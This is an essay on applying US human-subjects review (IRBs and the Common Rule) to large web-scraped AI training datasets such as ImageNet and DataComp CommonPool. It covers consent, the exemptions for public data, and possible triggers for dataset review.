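# Institutional Review Boards for AI Training Data: What US Human-Subjects Review Offers and What Dataset Review Would Need

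## How US research review works and how large datasets are built

In *Large Image Datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane called for mandatory Institutional Review Boards for the curation of large-scale datasets. An Institutional Review Board (IRB) is a committee that must approve certain kinds of research on people in the United States before the research starts. It can also require changes or stop a study already running. Prabhu and Birhane were writing about collections of images for training computer vision systems, the software that sorts, searches and generates pictures. Curators, the people or organisations that select, filter and release these datasets, collect the images from websites, and many of the images show people.

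Prabhu, then at the company UnifyID, and Birhane, then at University College Dublin, began by contrasting computer vision with medicine and psychology, where informed consent has governed the collection of data about people, including photographs, for decades. Computer vision curators had gathered tens of millions of pictures of people without their consent or knowledge, and without approval from any IRB. The paper's first table lists well-known examples, including three sizes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to develop much of modern computer vision.

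| Dataset, largest first | Obtained with consent | Total images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | 0 | over 300 million | 18,000 |
| Tiny Images | 0 | 79 million | 76,000 |
| Tencent-ML | 0 | 18 million | 11,000 |
| ImageNet, by version | 0 | 14 million, 12 million or 1 million | 22,000, 11,000 or 1,000 |
| Places | 0 | 11 million | 400 |
| Open Images | 0 | 9 million | 20,000 |

The paper doesn't describe any count that produced the zeros. They mean that no curator had a procedure for asking the people pictured, and they would still be zeros if all those people were happy to be included. Most of the images show no people, but the rest still include a very large number of people whom nobody asked. The makers of Tiny Images, who have since withdrawn it, put the share of images with people at 23 percent. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-analysis software over the 1.2 million images in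 the smallest version of ImageNet and found people in 83,436 of them, about 7 percent.

One reason for a board to review image datasets is that the people in them can be identified, the most immediate danger that Prabhu and Birhane describe. Face search engines match a photograph to a name for a small fee. Prabhu and Birhane used these services to identify women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors, who appear in ImageNet in beach photographs taken without their consent. They withheld further details to avoid drawing more attention to the pictures.

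Prabhu and Birhane also argue that because computer vision researchers accepted ImageNet without much scrutiny, companies and universities went on to build larger datasets, some of which outsiders could not inspect. Their example is JFT-300M, whose curators had disclosed so little that there was no official public explanation of what "JFT" stood for. In Open Images, its public relative, they found photographs of children included without consent, and they checked this with the uploader on the photo site Flickr. Curators often rely on the Creative Commons licences on such pictures, which permit reuse. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy because the licence covers copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and does not show that the person pictured consented.

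They worried about models as well as datasets. If a model is trained on images taken without consent, whatever developers build with it also depends on those images, and outsiders can sometimes recover training faces from the model. Labels also do harm, because someone has to decide what counts as a normal way to look or behave, and Tiny Images still had slurs among its categories when they wrote.

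Prabhu and Birhane leave open who would sit on an IRB for datasets, what it would ask of a curator and what it could forbid. Their section on remedies deals instead with removing or replacing images, blurring faces, training on synthetic pictures, giving better instructions to the workers who check images, and publishing "audit cards" that list a dataset's known faults. Designing an IRB for datasets takes some knowledge of how research boards work and how datasets are built.

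### Where the boards came from

Modern rules on research with people go back to the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and it became the model for later codes, including the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, drew attention to unethical research in American medicine. His article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 studies that had endangered patients, who often did not know they were part of an experiment.

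In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service followed the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred poor Black men in rural Alabama. It kept withholding treatment long after an effective one was generally available, and the study ended only in 1972, after the press reported it. In July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and told it to identify the principles that should underlie research on people.

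The federal health department had turned its guidelines into regulation six weeks earlier. *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* (National Academies Press) sets the successive texts side by side, and the first is very short. It applied to the department's grants and contracts. A committee at the funded organisation had to determine whether the work would put anyone at risk. If so, the committee had to find that the benefits and the knowledge to be gained outweighed the risk, that the subjects' rights and welfare would be adequately protected, that the researchers would obtain legally effective consent, and that the work would be reviewed at timely intervals. The regulation did not define "research" or "human subject", and it had no exemptions or expedited review.

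The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects produced *The Belmont Report* (1979), named after the conference centre where its members first drafted it. The report sets out three principles and ties each to something researchers have to do. The Department of Health and Human Services, which maintains the text, dates the report to 1978, and the Federal Register notice followed in April 1979.

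Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. The Commission applied this principle through informed consent, which it divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It judged that telling subjects what doctors customarily disclose, or what a reasonable patient would want to know, was insufficient. A research subject is in essence a volunteer and may want to know much more than a patient who needs treatment. The Commission therefore proposed the standard of "the reasonable volunteer", who understands that the procedure is not necessary for their care and must decide whether to help further knowledge.

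The Commission treated beneficence as an obligation rather than a kindness. It has two rules: do no harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Researchers and committees apply it by assessing risks and benefits, and they must consider both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Commission included psychological, legal, social and economic harm as well as physical injury. It acknowledged that "balancing" risks and benefits is a metaphor, since figures are rarely available, but it still wanted committees to be systematic.

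Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it applies to the selection of subjects. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, research subjects were mostly poor ward patients, while the improvements in care went mainly to private patients. Tuskegee used disadvantaged men to study a disease that was not confined to them. The Commission therefore asked for scrutiny of whether researchers were choosing a group "simply because of their easy availability" or because its members were easy to manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the problem being studied. The web is attractive as a source of data in large part because its content is easily available.

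When the department rewrote its regulation in 1981, it drew on this work but also narrowed the regulation's scope. A 1979 draft had defined a human subject as anyone about whom a researcher obtains "identifiable information"; the final text changed this to "identifiable private information". The draft would also have required review of research the department did not fund if the institution received research money from the department, and the final text dropped this requirement. The final text also added exemptions, including one for existing data that are publicly available. These three changes predate the web, but they matter a great deal for datasets taken from it.

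In 1991 fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of the regulation, which is why people call it the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule then stayed virtually unchanged until 2017. By that time much health research consisted of analysing stored data and tissue, and researchers often never met the people they came from. The 2017 revision, which institutions had to follow from January 2019, addressed this in part through "broad consent", a general permission for later research on stored material. It was not written with AI training in mind. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed two questions for policymakers: whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable private information to develop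 AI, and whether it should apply to such work at all.

### One study before a board

In a hypothetical but typical case, a psychologist at an American university has a federal grant to keep sixty adult volunteers awake for thirty-six hours and test their memory at intervals. She writes a protocol describing her research question, her procedures, how she will recruit people, what she will record and where she will keep it. She submits it to an IRB with the consent form. Her university has already assured the government in writing that it will follow the Common Rule, and before she begins, it must certify that an IRB has approved the study.

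Whether the current rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a study depends first on two definitions. Research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information, meaning that the researcher can readily ascertain who the person is. The sleep study clearly meets both definitions, because it is an experiment and its subjects will be in the psychologist's laboratory.

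How closely a study is then reviewed depends on what it involves. If the psychologist had only sent out an anonymous questionnaire about sleep, the study would be exempt, meaning free from most of the rule's requirements, including ordinary IRB review. The eight categories of exempt research on people include surveys, classroom research and taste tests. A few exemptions apply only if a board carries out a "limited" review, which for surveys and interviews means checking the provisions for privacy and confidentiality.

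Expedited review is for research that appears on a list published by the government and carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater risk than daily life or routine examinations. The 1998 list includes voice and video recordings made for research and, more relevant to AI training, data collected solely for purposes other than research. The board's chair or an experienced member can approve such a study without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it.

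A day and a half without sleep is arguably worse than anything in daily life or at a check-up, so the psychologist's study goes to a meeting of the full board. More than half the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Section 46.111 of the rule contains the criteria for approval. The board has to find that the study satisfies all of them:

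1. The study minimizes risks to subjects by using sound procedures that do not expose them needlessly. A member might ask whether twenty-four hours awake would answer the question just as well.
2. The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge. The board should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, for instance on public policy.
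3. The selection of subjects is equitable. If the psychologist planned to recruit only people short of money, she would have some explaining to do.
4. She will seek informed consent from each prospective subject, or from a legal representative, to the extent that the rule requires it.
5. She will document that consent, normally with a signed form, unless the board properly waives the paperwork.
6. Where appropriate, she will monitor the data as they come in to keep the subjects safe.
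7. Where appropriate, there are adequate provisions for the subjects' privacy and for the confidentiality of the data.

If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as children and prisoners are, the study also needs additional safeguards. These criteria clearly reflect the Belmont principles. The 1974 regulation did not address the selection of subjects. That criterion was added in the 1979 draft, after the Commission had done its work.

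The rule requires the consent form to open with the key information that would help someone decide whether to take part. The psychologist must say in the form that the study is research and explain its purpose, how long it will last and what will happen. She must also describe the foreseeable risks, any benefits, how far the records will stay confidential, and what help is available to a volunteer who is harmed. The form must give volunteers the name of someone to contact and tell them that they can leave at any time without penalty. It must also tell them whether researchers may later remove the names from their data and reuse it without asking again. An IRB can waive consent altogether if a study meets set conditions, one of which is that it poses no more than minimal risk.

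The board can approve the study, require changes or turn it down. If it turns the study down, it must give its reasons in writing, and the psychologist has a right to respond. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not allow one to go ahead without the board's approval.

The board continues to oversee the study after it begins. The psychologist needs the board's approval to change the procedures, except to remove an immediate hazard to a volunteer, and she must promptly report unanticipated problems. The board reviews the study again at least once a year and may send an observer to watch her obtain consent or run the sessions. If she doesn't follow its requirements, or if a volunteer suffers unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or terminate its approval. It must then tell the university and the funding agency why.

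As an exception to these requirements, yearly review normally ends once only data analysis remains, even if the data identify people. The drafters seem to have assumed that the dangerous part of a study is over once the last volunteer leaves. Collecting a dataset from the web involves no volunteers, so the whole project consists of handling data.

### One dataset, from web archive to release

DataComp CommonPool is a useful comparison because its curators documented nearly every stage of its construction. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues released it in *DataComp* (2023) as the raw material for a contest to find the best training set. Machine learning researchers usually compete over training methods on a fixed dataset, but in this contest the training code is fixed and entrants either choose a subset of CommonPool or bring in other data. They use their training set to train a CLIP model, which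 learns to match images with captions, and test the model on 38 tasks.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of the dataset, breaks its construction into six steps and names the parties involved, some of whom play their part well before any curator does. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a woman at her graduation, and the photographer's company puts it on a website as an advertisement. The woman, who may not know the picture is online, is the data subject, the person the data are about. The photographer owns the copyright, at least at first. The company is the uploader, and whoever maintains the website is the site host.

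A web archiver then copies the page. For CommonPool this was Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and stores what it finds in enormous unformatted archives. The curators took its snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted each image's address and alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. The alt-text serves as the caption in the dataset. After the curators removed repeated pairs of address and text, about 88 billion pairs remained. This step did not compare the images themselves, so the same photograph at two addresses counted twice.

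The curators then tried to download about 40 billion of the images between December 2022 and March 2023. Many links were dead and some servers restricted the traffic, so they obtained about 16.8 billion.

The curators then filtered the pairs with two programs. One scored every caption for threats, insults, obscenity and sexual content, and the other scored every image for explicit material. Together they removed around 19 percent of the pairs, leaving 13.6 billion. People were involved mainly in setting up the programs. The curators spot-checked captions from a random million to choose a cut-off, and compared the image filter with a commercial Google service on 40,000 images. A third program drew boxes around faces so that the download software could blur them. The curators checked its output by eye on 3,293 images, roughly one for every four million in the finished pool. Hong and colleagues'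 audit later found that the program had missed a great many faces.

The curators then removed images that nearly matched those in the 38 tests. This deduplication was meant to keep the contest fair and had nothing to do with the people in the pictures. It removed about 3 percent of the downloads, leaving 13.1 billion pairs, from which the curators drew 12.8 billion at random.

CommonPool was released as a table of 12.8 billion links to images, without the images themselves. Each link comes with a caption and other information, such as the original image's size, the coordinates of any detected faces, and a digital fingerprint for checking whether the image at that address has changed. Users download the images by running a program that visits the addresses, so each user scrapes the web again. The program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns that off.

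The distributor is Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models for others to download. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. The people who download them to train models are the model developers. Other people use the finished model or are subject to decisions it helps make, such as a job applicant whose application it screens but who may never have appeared in the data.

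Gadre and colleagues published CommonPool with a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about how a dataset was made. In answer to the question about ethical review, they wrote that no formal review had taken place. They had followed the method of an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, whose curators thought IRB review unnecessary because they did not intervene with the people depicted and the data were public. They added that a conference's ethics reviewers had found no serious issues with LAION-5B and that CommonPool's filtering was stricter. Elsewhere in the datasheet, they acknowledge that the pool very probably contains sensitive data and that nobody notified the people in it. The two reasons they borrowed from LAION-5B's curators, no intervention and public data, follow the wording of the Common Rule fairly closely.

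### What a board expects to find

Comparing the two cases shows the problem with Prabhu and Birhane's proposal. In the sleep study, the psychologist decides who takes part, what happens to them and what goes into the records, and she answers to the board for all of it. For the graduation photograph, those decisions are split among several parties. The company published it, Common Crawl copied it, the curators kept its address, Hugging Face distributes the address, and a developer the others may never have heard of decides what to do with the picture.

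The curators belonged to more than a dozen universities, companies and nonprofit organisations in several countries. The Common Rule partly addresses this by requiring a single IRB to review the American part of a joint federal project. But partners in a joint project have agreed to work together, and the uploader and the curators had no such agreement. A board with authority over the curators would also have no authority over the developers.

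A protocol also describes a study with a defined question, procedure and end. CommonPool was released so that other people could select parts of it for experiments that nobody had yet planned. Its curators describe it as a research artifact, advise against using it in software that makes decisions about people, and do not condone its use in surveillance or military applications. But Hong and colleagues point out that the licence on the table of links does not prohibit commercial use.

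The Common Rule allows a scientist to receive a grant without definite plans for human subjects, provided that an IRB approves the project before any subject becomes involved. This works because the same scientist comes back to the same board. But once a dataset is released, strangers decide how to use it, and it already contains people's data.

The psychologist has the names and telephone numbers of sixty subjects, while the curators have 12.8 billion rows, an unknown share of which concern people, and no list of those people. Gadre and colleagues warn that a name in a caption may not be the name of the person in the picture. A right to leave at any time is of little use to people who don't know they are taking part.

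Besides laboratory research with people, boards review studies of stored medical records and tissue in which the researcher never meets the subjects. Broad consent exists for this second kind of work. But in those studies a hospital or research team had usually met the person at some point and could have asked for consent, whereas the people who built CommonPool never had that chance.

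## Which datasets would reach a board under current rules

CommonPool's curators said they went without ethics review because they had not intervened with anyone and the data were public. Those reasons are less decisive under the Common Rule than they appear. A project needs an IRB's approval only if it is research, has the right connection to the federal government, and uses information about living people. Unless the researchers deal with those people directly, the information must also be both private and identifiable. A project that meets all these conditions may still qualify for an exemption.

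### Federal support and the meaning of research

The Code of Federal Regulations applies the Common Rule to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by" a federal department or agency that has adopted it. In most cases, the research is covered because it has a federal grant. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) notes that the rule also binds institutions that have agreed to follow it. A company that pays for its own dataset and has made no such commitment is normally outside the rule, whatever the dataset contains.

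CommonPool had federal funding. Gadre and colleagues list several grants from the National Science Foundation, which follows the Common Rule, along with gifts from Google, Microsoft and others and computing time from Stability AI. Some of them worked at Apple and Google. The grants might not have brought every partner's share of the work under the rule, but they make it hard to argue that the whole project was outside it. If it is unclear whether the rule applies, the head of the funding agency makes the final decision.

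CommonPool also clearly counts as research meant to yield "generalizable knowledge", because its curators ran more than three hundred baseline experiments on how the choice of training data affects a model and published the results. A dataset that a company builds for a single product is harder to classify, since the company arguably wants a working tool rather than general knowledge.

SACHRP, the US health secretary's advisory committee on human research protections until 2025, considered a version of this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted the argument where developers will use an algorithm only on the data they built it from. If they plan to use it on a wider community or on data not yet collected, SACHRP considered the work no different from developing a diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight.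 Companies build nearly all their models for use on new data, so training them is research by this standard. But SACHRP could only advise, and a company without federal support doesn't have to decide whether its training is research.

SACHRP also held that collecting data for some other purpose is not research, even if researchers use the data later. The company that posted the graduation photograph was advertising itself, and Common Crawl was probably not doing research when it copied the page. The rule can therefore apply only once the curators start working with the data. The rule also explicitly excludes some activities, including journalism and authorized national security operations. An intelligence agency could build a face dataset for its own operations without IRB review, even though federal employees would be doing the work.

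### Whether a scraped picture is "about" anyone

The volunteers in the sleep study are human subjects because the psychologist interacts with them. People in scraped pictures could qualify only under the other half of the definition, which covers obtaining identifiable private information and requires no contact. LAION-5B's curators were right that they had not intervened with anyone, but they could still have obtained such information.

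Under either half, the information has to be "about" a living individual. On SACHRP's reading, a scraped face counts as information about the person, even if a curator objects that CommonPool is about filtering methods and that nobody on the project was interested in the woman at her graduation. SACHRP considered a nearly identical case, in which a researcher characterizes human faces using images scraped from websites. It compared the work to collecting laboratory samples to establish the normal range for a test, where the donors are human subjects even though the researcher doesn't care about any particular one. SACHRP believed that the drafters had never intended boards to ask whether each piece of identifiable information was really about someone, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions on exemptions.

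Kaushik and colleagues attach more importance to the word "about", with good reason, because they were writing about crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire online for small tasks such as labelling data. A crowdworker who marks the verbs in a sentence supplies information about the sentence, not about themselves. If everyone who supplied information were a human subject, every member of every research team would be one too. Boards disagree on this. Whittier College's IRB has said that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human-subjects research, while Loyola University's has counted almost any interaction with participants if the results will be published. Kaushik and colleagues want the federal Office for Human Research Protections to define "about" more precisely.

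Their distinction doesn't help a curator of photographs much. They explain that a study measuring patients' blood pressure obtains information about those patients, even though its purpose is to learn about everyone with the disease. In the same way, a photograph of a woman on a beach is about her. The word "about" could matter more for text. A restaurant review comes from its writer but is about the restaurant. If the writer mentions having an allergy, the review is also about the writer.

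### Private and identifiable

The rule defines private information by what people can reasonably expect. The definition includes behaviour in a setting where someone can expect "that no observation or recording is taking place". It also includes information that people gave for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public", such as a medical record.

Much of the web fails this test. The woman at her graduation posed for a photographer at a public event. She may not have expected to appear in an advertisement, but few boards would call the picture private. A hospital photograph is more likely to count as private, and such photographs do turn up. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the curators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Gadre and colleagues conceded in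 CommonPool's datasheet that the pool might contain confidential information that someone had posted maliciously or without knowing it was confidential. The test therefore excludes most of the dataset, but an unknown amount remains.

Private information must also be identifiable, which depends largely on how "readily" a researcher can work out who someone is. Face search engines like those that Prabhu and Birhane used have made this much easier, and Gadre and colleagues thought that people in CommonPool might still be identifiable after blurring. The 2017 revision required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiability within a year and at least every four years after that. In 2022 SACHRP called this re-examination overdue and asked the health secretary to consider whether identifiability was still a useful limit, since researchers can now infer much about people whose names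 they never learn.

### The exemption for public data

A federally funded dataset that contains private, identifiable information can still be exempt from review under 46.104(d)(4). This exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information from another source. A project needs to meet only one of its four clauses. Clause (iii) covers health information that other privacy regulations already protect, and clause (iv) covers certain federal uses of government data, so curators of web data would rely on clause (i) or (ii).

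Clause (i) applies if the information is "publicly available", a phrase the rule does not define. The clause matters only for private information that has become public, because non-private information about a stranger does not make that person a human subject. A hospital photograph leaked onto a website is private because the patient expected confidentiality, and it may be identifiable because the file has a name on it. Read literally, clause (i) still exempts it because anyone can download it. The exemption does not depend on who made the information public or whether they had the right to.

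Some institutions read "publicly available" more narrowly. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) defines public data as data that anyone can obtain without special qualifications, permissions or privileges. It excludes social media posts that the owner has marked private and anything under copyright. Since copyright covers most photographs on the web, most of CommonPool would fall outside clause (i) under this reading. But the same guidance gives library material as an example of public data, and most recent library books are also under copyright. The guidance was probably not written with billions of scraped images in mind.

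Under clause (ii), the researcher must record the information so that nobody can readily work out who the subjects are, must not contact them, and must not re-identify them. This suits someone who goes through medical files and notes down only ages and diagnoses, but not CommonPool, which includes names in captions and links to the original, unblurred pictures. The promise not to re-identify anyone would also bind only the investigator, and other people have downloaded the DataComp datasets millions of times.

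The exemption also applies to children's information. A federally funded researcher who interviews schoolchildren about their friendships cannot use the separate exemption for surveys and interviews, but one who downloads the same children's photographs from public websites can use clause (i).

Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt and that an IRB has to certify the exemption. But the section of the rule they cite gives boards authority over exempt research only where the exemption depends on a limited review, and this exemption does not. An institution can still expect its researchers to check with the board.

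Hong and colleagues consulted their institution's IRB about their audit of CommonPool, which looked for names, faces and identity documents and found all three. The IRB decided that the audit was not human-subjects research because the dataset came from the web. The decision also covered the researchers' checks on whether people whose résumés they had found had an online presence. The researchers took their own precautions, keeping the images on a secure server and adding false details to published examples so that nobody could trace the people in them. They have since called on university IRBs to re-examine their exemption procedures and the web-scraped datasets they approved in the past.

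One board's decision does not bind another, but this one was not unusual. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) reports that IRBs generally treat public data as exempt or as not involving human subjects. SACHRP thought only a small part of AI research on existing data would require review. An example would be a federally funded project that copied posts and names from a password-protected support group. SACHRP expected boards to class even the projects that did require review as minimal risk and give them only expedited review. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved.

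### Three curators with the same dataset

Suppose three organisations each build CommonPool in the same way, with the same pictures of the same people. Only the curator and the funding source differ.

| Curator | Does the Common Rule apply? | Is the project research? | Where it leaves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a federal grant | Yes | Yes | Most pictures are not private; the exemption for public data covers the rest |
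| Nonprofit with private money | Only if it has agreed to follow the rule | Yes | At the start; if it has agreed, at the same points as the university |
| Company with its own money | Only if it has agreed to follow the rule | Disputed, but yes on SACHRP's view if the model is for use on new data | At the start |

None of the three has to get a board's approval, but they fall outside the rules for different reasons, so bringing them in would take different changes. Deleting clause (i) would have no effect on the company, or on a nonprofit that had made no commitment. For the university, it would still leave out most of the pictures, because they would not count as private information. Requiring boards to review scraped photographs would also mean changing the definition of "private".

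The Common Rule allows the head of an agency to impose some or all of its requirements on research the agency supports, even if that research would otherwise be exempt or outside the rule. The National Science Foundation could therefore make IRB review a condition of its grants to universities for web-scraped datasets, which would be quicker than waiting for every other agency to agree on a revision. It has no comparable power over companies it does not fund.

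This leaves academic curators open to government oversight while companies do as they like. Brown and colleagues describe the technology industry's norms on scraping as broad and flexible. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all collect web content continually, for profit and without explicit permission. When Google caught Microsoft's search engine copying its results, a Microsoft vice president admitted it and said everyone in the business did the same. SACHRP asked whether federally funded research should meet a higher standard than commerce, but left the question open. It observed that the Common Rule allows people to avoid the question because it classifies so much information as "public".

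The difference between researchers and companies matters more because companies train on datasets built for research, so a company can benefit from a researcher's exemption without needing one of its own. LAION, the German nonprofit behind LAION-5B, intended its dataset for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. According to Hong and colleagues, the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen all disclosed that they had trained on parts of it.

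### The argument over public data

The first argument for exempting public data is the burden of review. A political scientist who counts the words in senators' posts puts nobody in much danger, and reviewing every such project would take up time that boards could spend on drug trials. Despite its doubts, SACHRP accepted that exemptions try to balance the value of new knowledge against people's control over their information. It thought the current approach was older than the methods researchers now use, but not necessarily wrong.

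The freedom to study what people and companies do in public is also valuable in itself. Brown and colleagues note that official access to social media data has become much harder to get. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging roughly $500,000 a year for comparable data. The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, less than three months before the US elections. Scraping is one of the few ways left to examine these platforms from outside. Journalists use it for investigations, and activists have scraped court records to make it easier to oversee the police. Hong and colleagues needed the same freedom to find passports in a public dataset, because they had to look through other people's pictures.

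Critics of the exemption reply that people care who sees their information and why, even when it was never secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Hong and colleagues found a picture in CommonPool with a caption naming a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview for a news article and submitted the photograph. Presumably the student was happy for the article's readers to see it, but that consent did not extend to its use in a training set.

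Obscurity also protects people, because a fact on one page among billions is hard to find unless you already know where to look. Scrapers remove that protection when they gather the pages in one place. LAION-5B's curators offered a search tool so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues note that anyone could use the same tool to gather information about somebody else.

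The public-data argument is weakest when someone other than the data subject put the information online. A man who posts his own holiday pictures has arguably accepted that strangers will see them, but that reasoning doesn't cover his daughter who appears in them, or a patient whose hospital photograph was leaked. Access can also change after collection. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains around 50 million samples from a site that now requires a login, and they could not tell whether it required one when the crawler visited.

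Unlike the Common Rule, privacy laws in California and Oregon generally treat information from a personal web page as publicly available only if the organisation using it has reasonable grounds to think that the person lawfully made it public. Both states also exempt government records and widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues argue that automated scraping can never provide such reasonable grounds, because a scraper cannot detect what anyone intended. This is their legal argument, not a court's ruling, but the laws show that legislators can define "publicly available" in terms of what people chose to do.

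A board would find it hard to apply contextual integrity to each of 12.8 billion rows, but it could apply it to types of website, treating photo albums, résumé hosts and patient forums differently from newspapers and shops. The best arguments for the exemption also concern researchers who read public material and publish findings about it. A curator publishes the material itself, or directions for collecting it, for purposes nobody has yet specified. Clause (i) treats the two alike, but I expect most people in the pictures would see a difference.

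### How often researchers have gone to a board

The main counts of IRB use in machine learning stop in 2020. Kaushik and colleagues cite a survey of 703 papers that used crowdworkers, published between 2015 and 2020 at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Only 14 of them, about 2 percent, mentioned IRB review or an exemption. Crowdworkers have a better claim to be human subjects than people in scraped pictures, because they deal with the researchers.

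Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched a large archive of NLP papers for terms such as "review board" and "ethics committee", and found that researchers had sought approval for fewer than 0.8 percent of the papers since 2006. They then read 58 papers closely to find out what the approval was for. It was for collecting data, often directly from people, in 24 papers, for annotation in 20, for scraping in seven, and for putting existing data to a new use in only one.

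The figure of seven out of 58 covers only approved projects, so it doesn't show how many scraping projects went ahead without approval. A low overall rate also doesn't prove that researchers were breaking rules. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) points out that many NLP papers involve no direct dealings with people and so would not need review. On the other hand, Santy and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone who had gone through review would fail to mention it.

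They also found that 52 of 7,730 university papers mentioned an IRB or something similar, compared with one of 841 industry papers. One mention is too few to give a reliable rate for industry, and companies may do less work with outside participants or collect their data separately from the research they publish. At CVPR, a major computer vision conference, fewer than 2.5 percent of papers in 2019 and 2020 mentioned review. The figure for CHI, a conference on how people use computers, was about 35 percent, but most papers there include a study with users.

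The author checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, includes an item on IRB approval for research with human subjects. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, answered that the item did not apply because all its datasets came from existing public sources. That may be correct for its tables, and one paper can't show how common the answer is. But CommonPool's curators could have given the same answer about 12.8 billion captioned pictures.

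### Other ways to decide what a board should see

A board for datasets would need some other trigger for review, and the simplest is size. Oregon's privacy law generally applies to organisations that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in a year, and California has a similar threshold for businesses, as well as others based on revenue. A size threshold would spare students with small projects. But curators don't know how many people their rows of data represent, and they could avoid review by splitting a large dataset into several smaller ones. Size is also an unreliable guide to harm, since a few thousand photographs from a clinic could do far more harm than a hundred million pictures of furniture.

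A board could instead review any dataset that contains faces. This would be easy to check, since some curators, including CommonPool's, already run face detectors. But almost every large collection of web images contains faces, so the rule would exclude few of them, and it would miss a caption that gives someone's name and illness.

Children have a stronger claim to special treatment. Oregon's law classifies the personal data of a known child as sensitive and requires consent for its use. If dataset review likewise covered only known children, curators could most easily avoid it by not checking whether their data included any. A board would do better to presume that any broad scrape of the web includes children's data unless the curators can show otherwise.

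Kaushik and colleagues propose that public release should trigger review, to close a loophole they found in the rule. One team can collect answers from crowdworkers, use them only to train a model, and publish them with anonymous worker codes. A second team can then use the published data to study the workers' behaviour without meeting them. Both studies might escape review, although a single team doing both would have needed it. The proposed amendment would add "releases" to the list of things a researcher might do with information obtained through interaction. It would not cover CommonPool, whose curators interacted with nobody, but lawmakers could write a similar amendment for scraped data.

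Release is a practical trigger for review because it happens at a definite time, someone is clearly responsible for it, and it is the last point at which the curators control every copy. But this trigger would place the burden on the curators who let outsiders inspect their work. JFT-300M would never go before a board, because its curators kept it inside the company, and other companies would have one more reason to keep their datasets private.

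Hong and colleagues suggest a test based on how curators collect the data. Under their proposed wording for state privacy laws, personal data from automated, large-scale or indiscriminate scraping would not count as publicly available unless the organisation could show that the person had knowingly allowed unrestricted use. Curators know their method before they start, so a board could apply this test without waiting for anyone to search the data. The test would cover both CommonPool and JFT-300M if it were combined with a size threshold and review were due before either release or the first training run. For JFT-300M, a board would also need authority over Google, which the Common Rule does not provide.

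## Consent when the people in the data cannot be asked

If a board had authority over a dataset like CommonPool, it would have to either require the curators to obtain informed consent or find grounds for waiving it. Scraping involves no consent, but boards regularly waive the requirement for studies of old medical records.

### What a researcher has to ask

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the psychologist running the sleep study must give her volunteers the information that a reasonable person would want, in language they understand, and enough opportunity to discuss it and think it over. She may not ask them to give up legal rights or to release her from liability for negligence. The terms that people accept when they join a photo site would mostly fail these tests, because few users read them, users have nobody to discuss them with, and many of the terms limit the company's liability.

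These requirements assume that the researcher can describe the study. CommonPool's curators could not have described experiments that other people had yet to plan. SACHRP saw problems even when AI researchers know what they want to do and can ask for consent. The consent form must list benefits to the subject or to others, but the only risks it must list are foreseeable risks to the subject. It can therefore leave out harms to groups, which SACHRP thought were the most important harms of AI research. SACHRP also wanted forms to warn people that someone may still be able to identify them after researchers remove their names.

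When relevant, a consent form must tell people that researchers may profit from their blood or tissue, and whether they will share in the profit. The rules require no such disclosure for photographs or writing, which is another gap.

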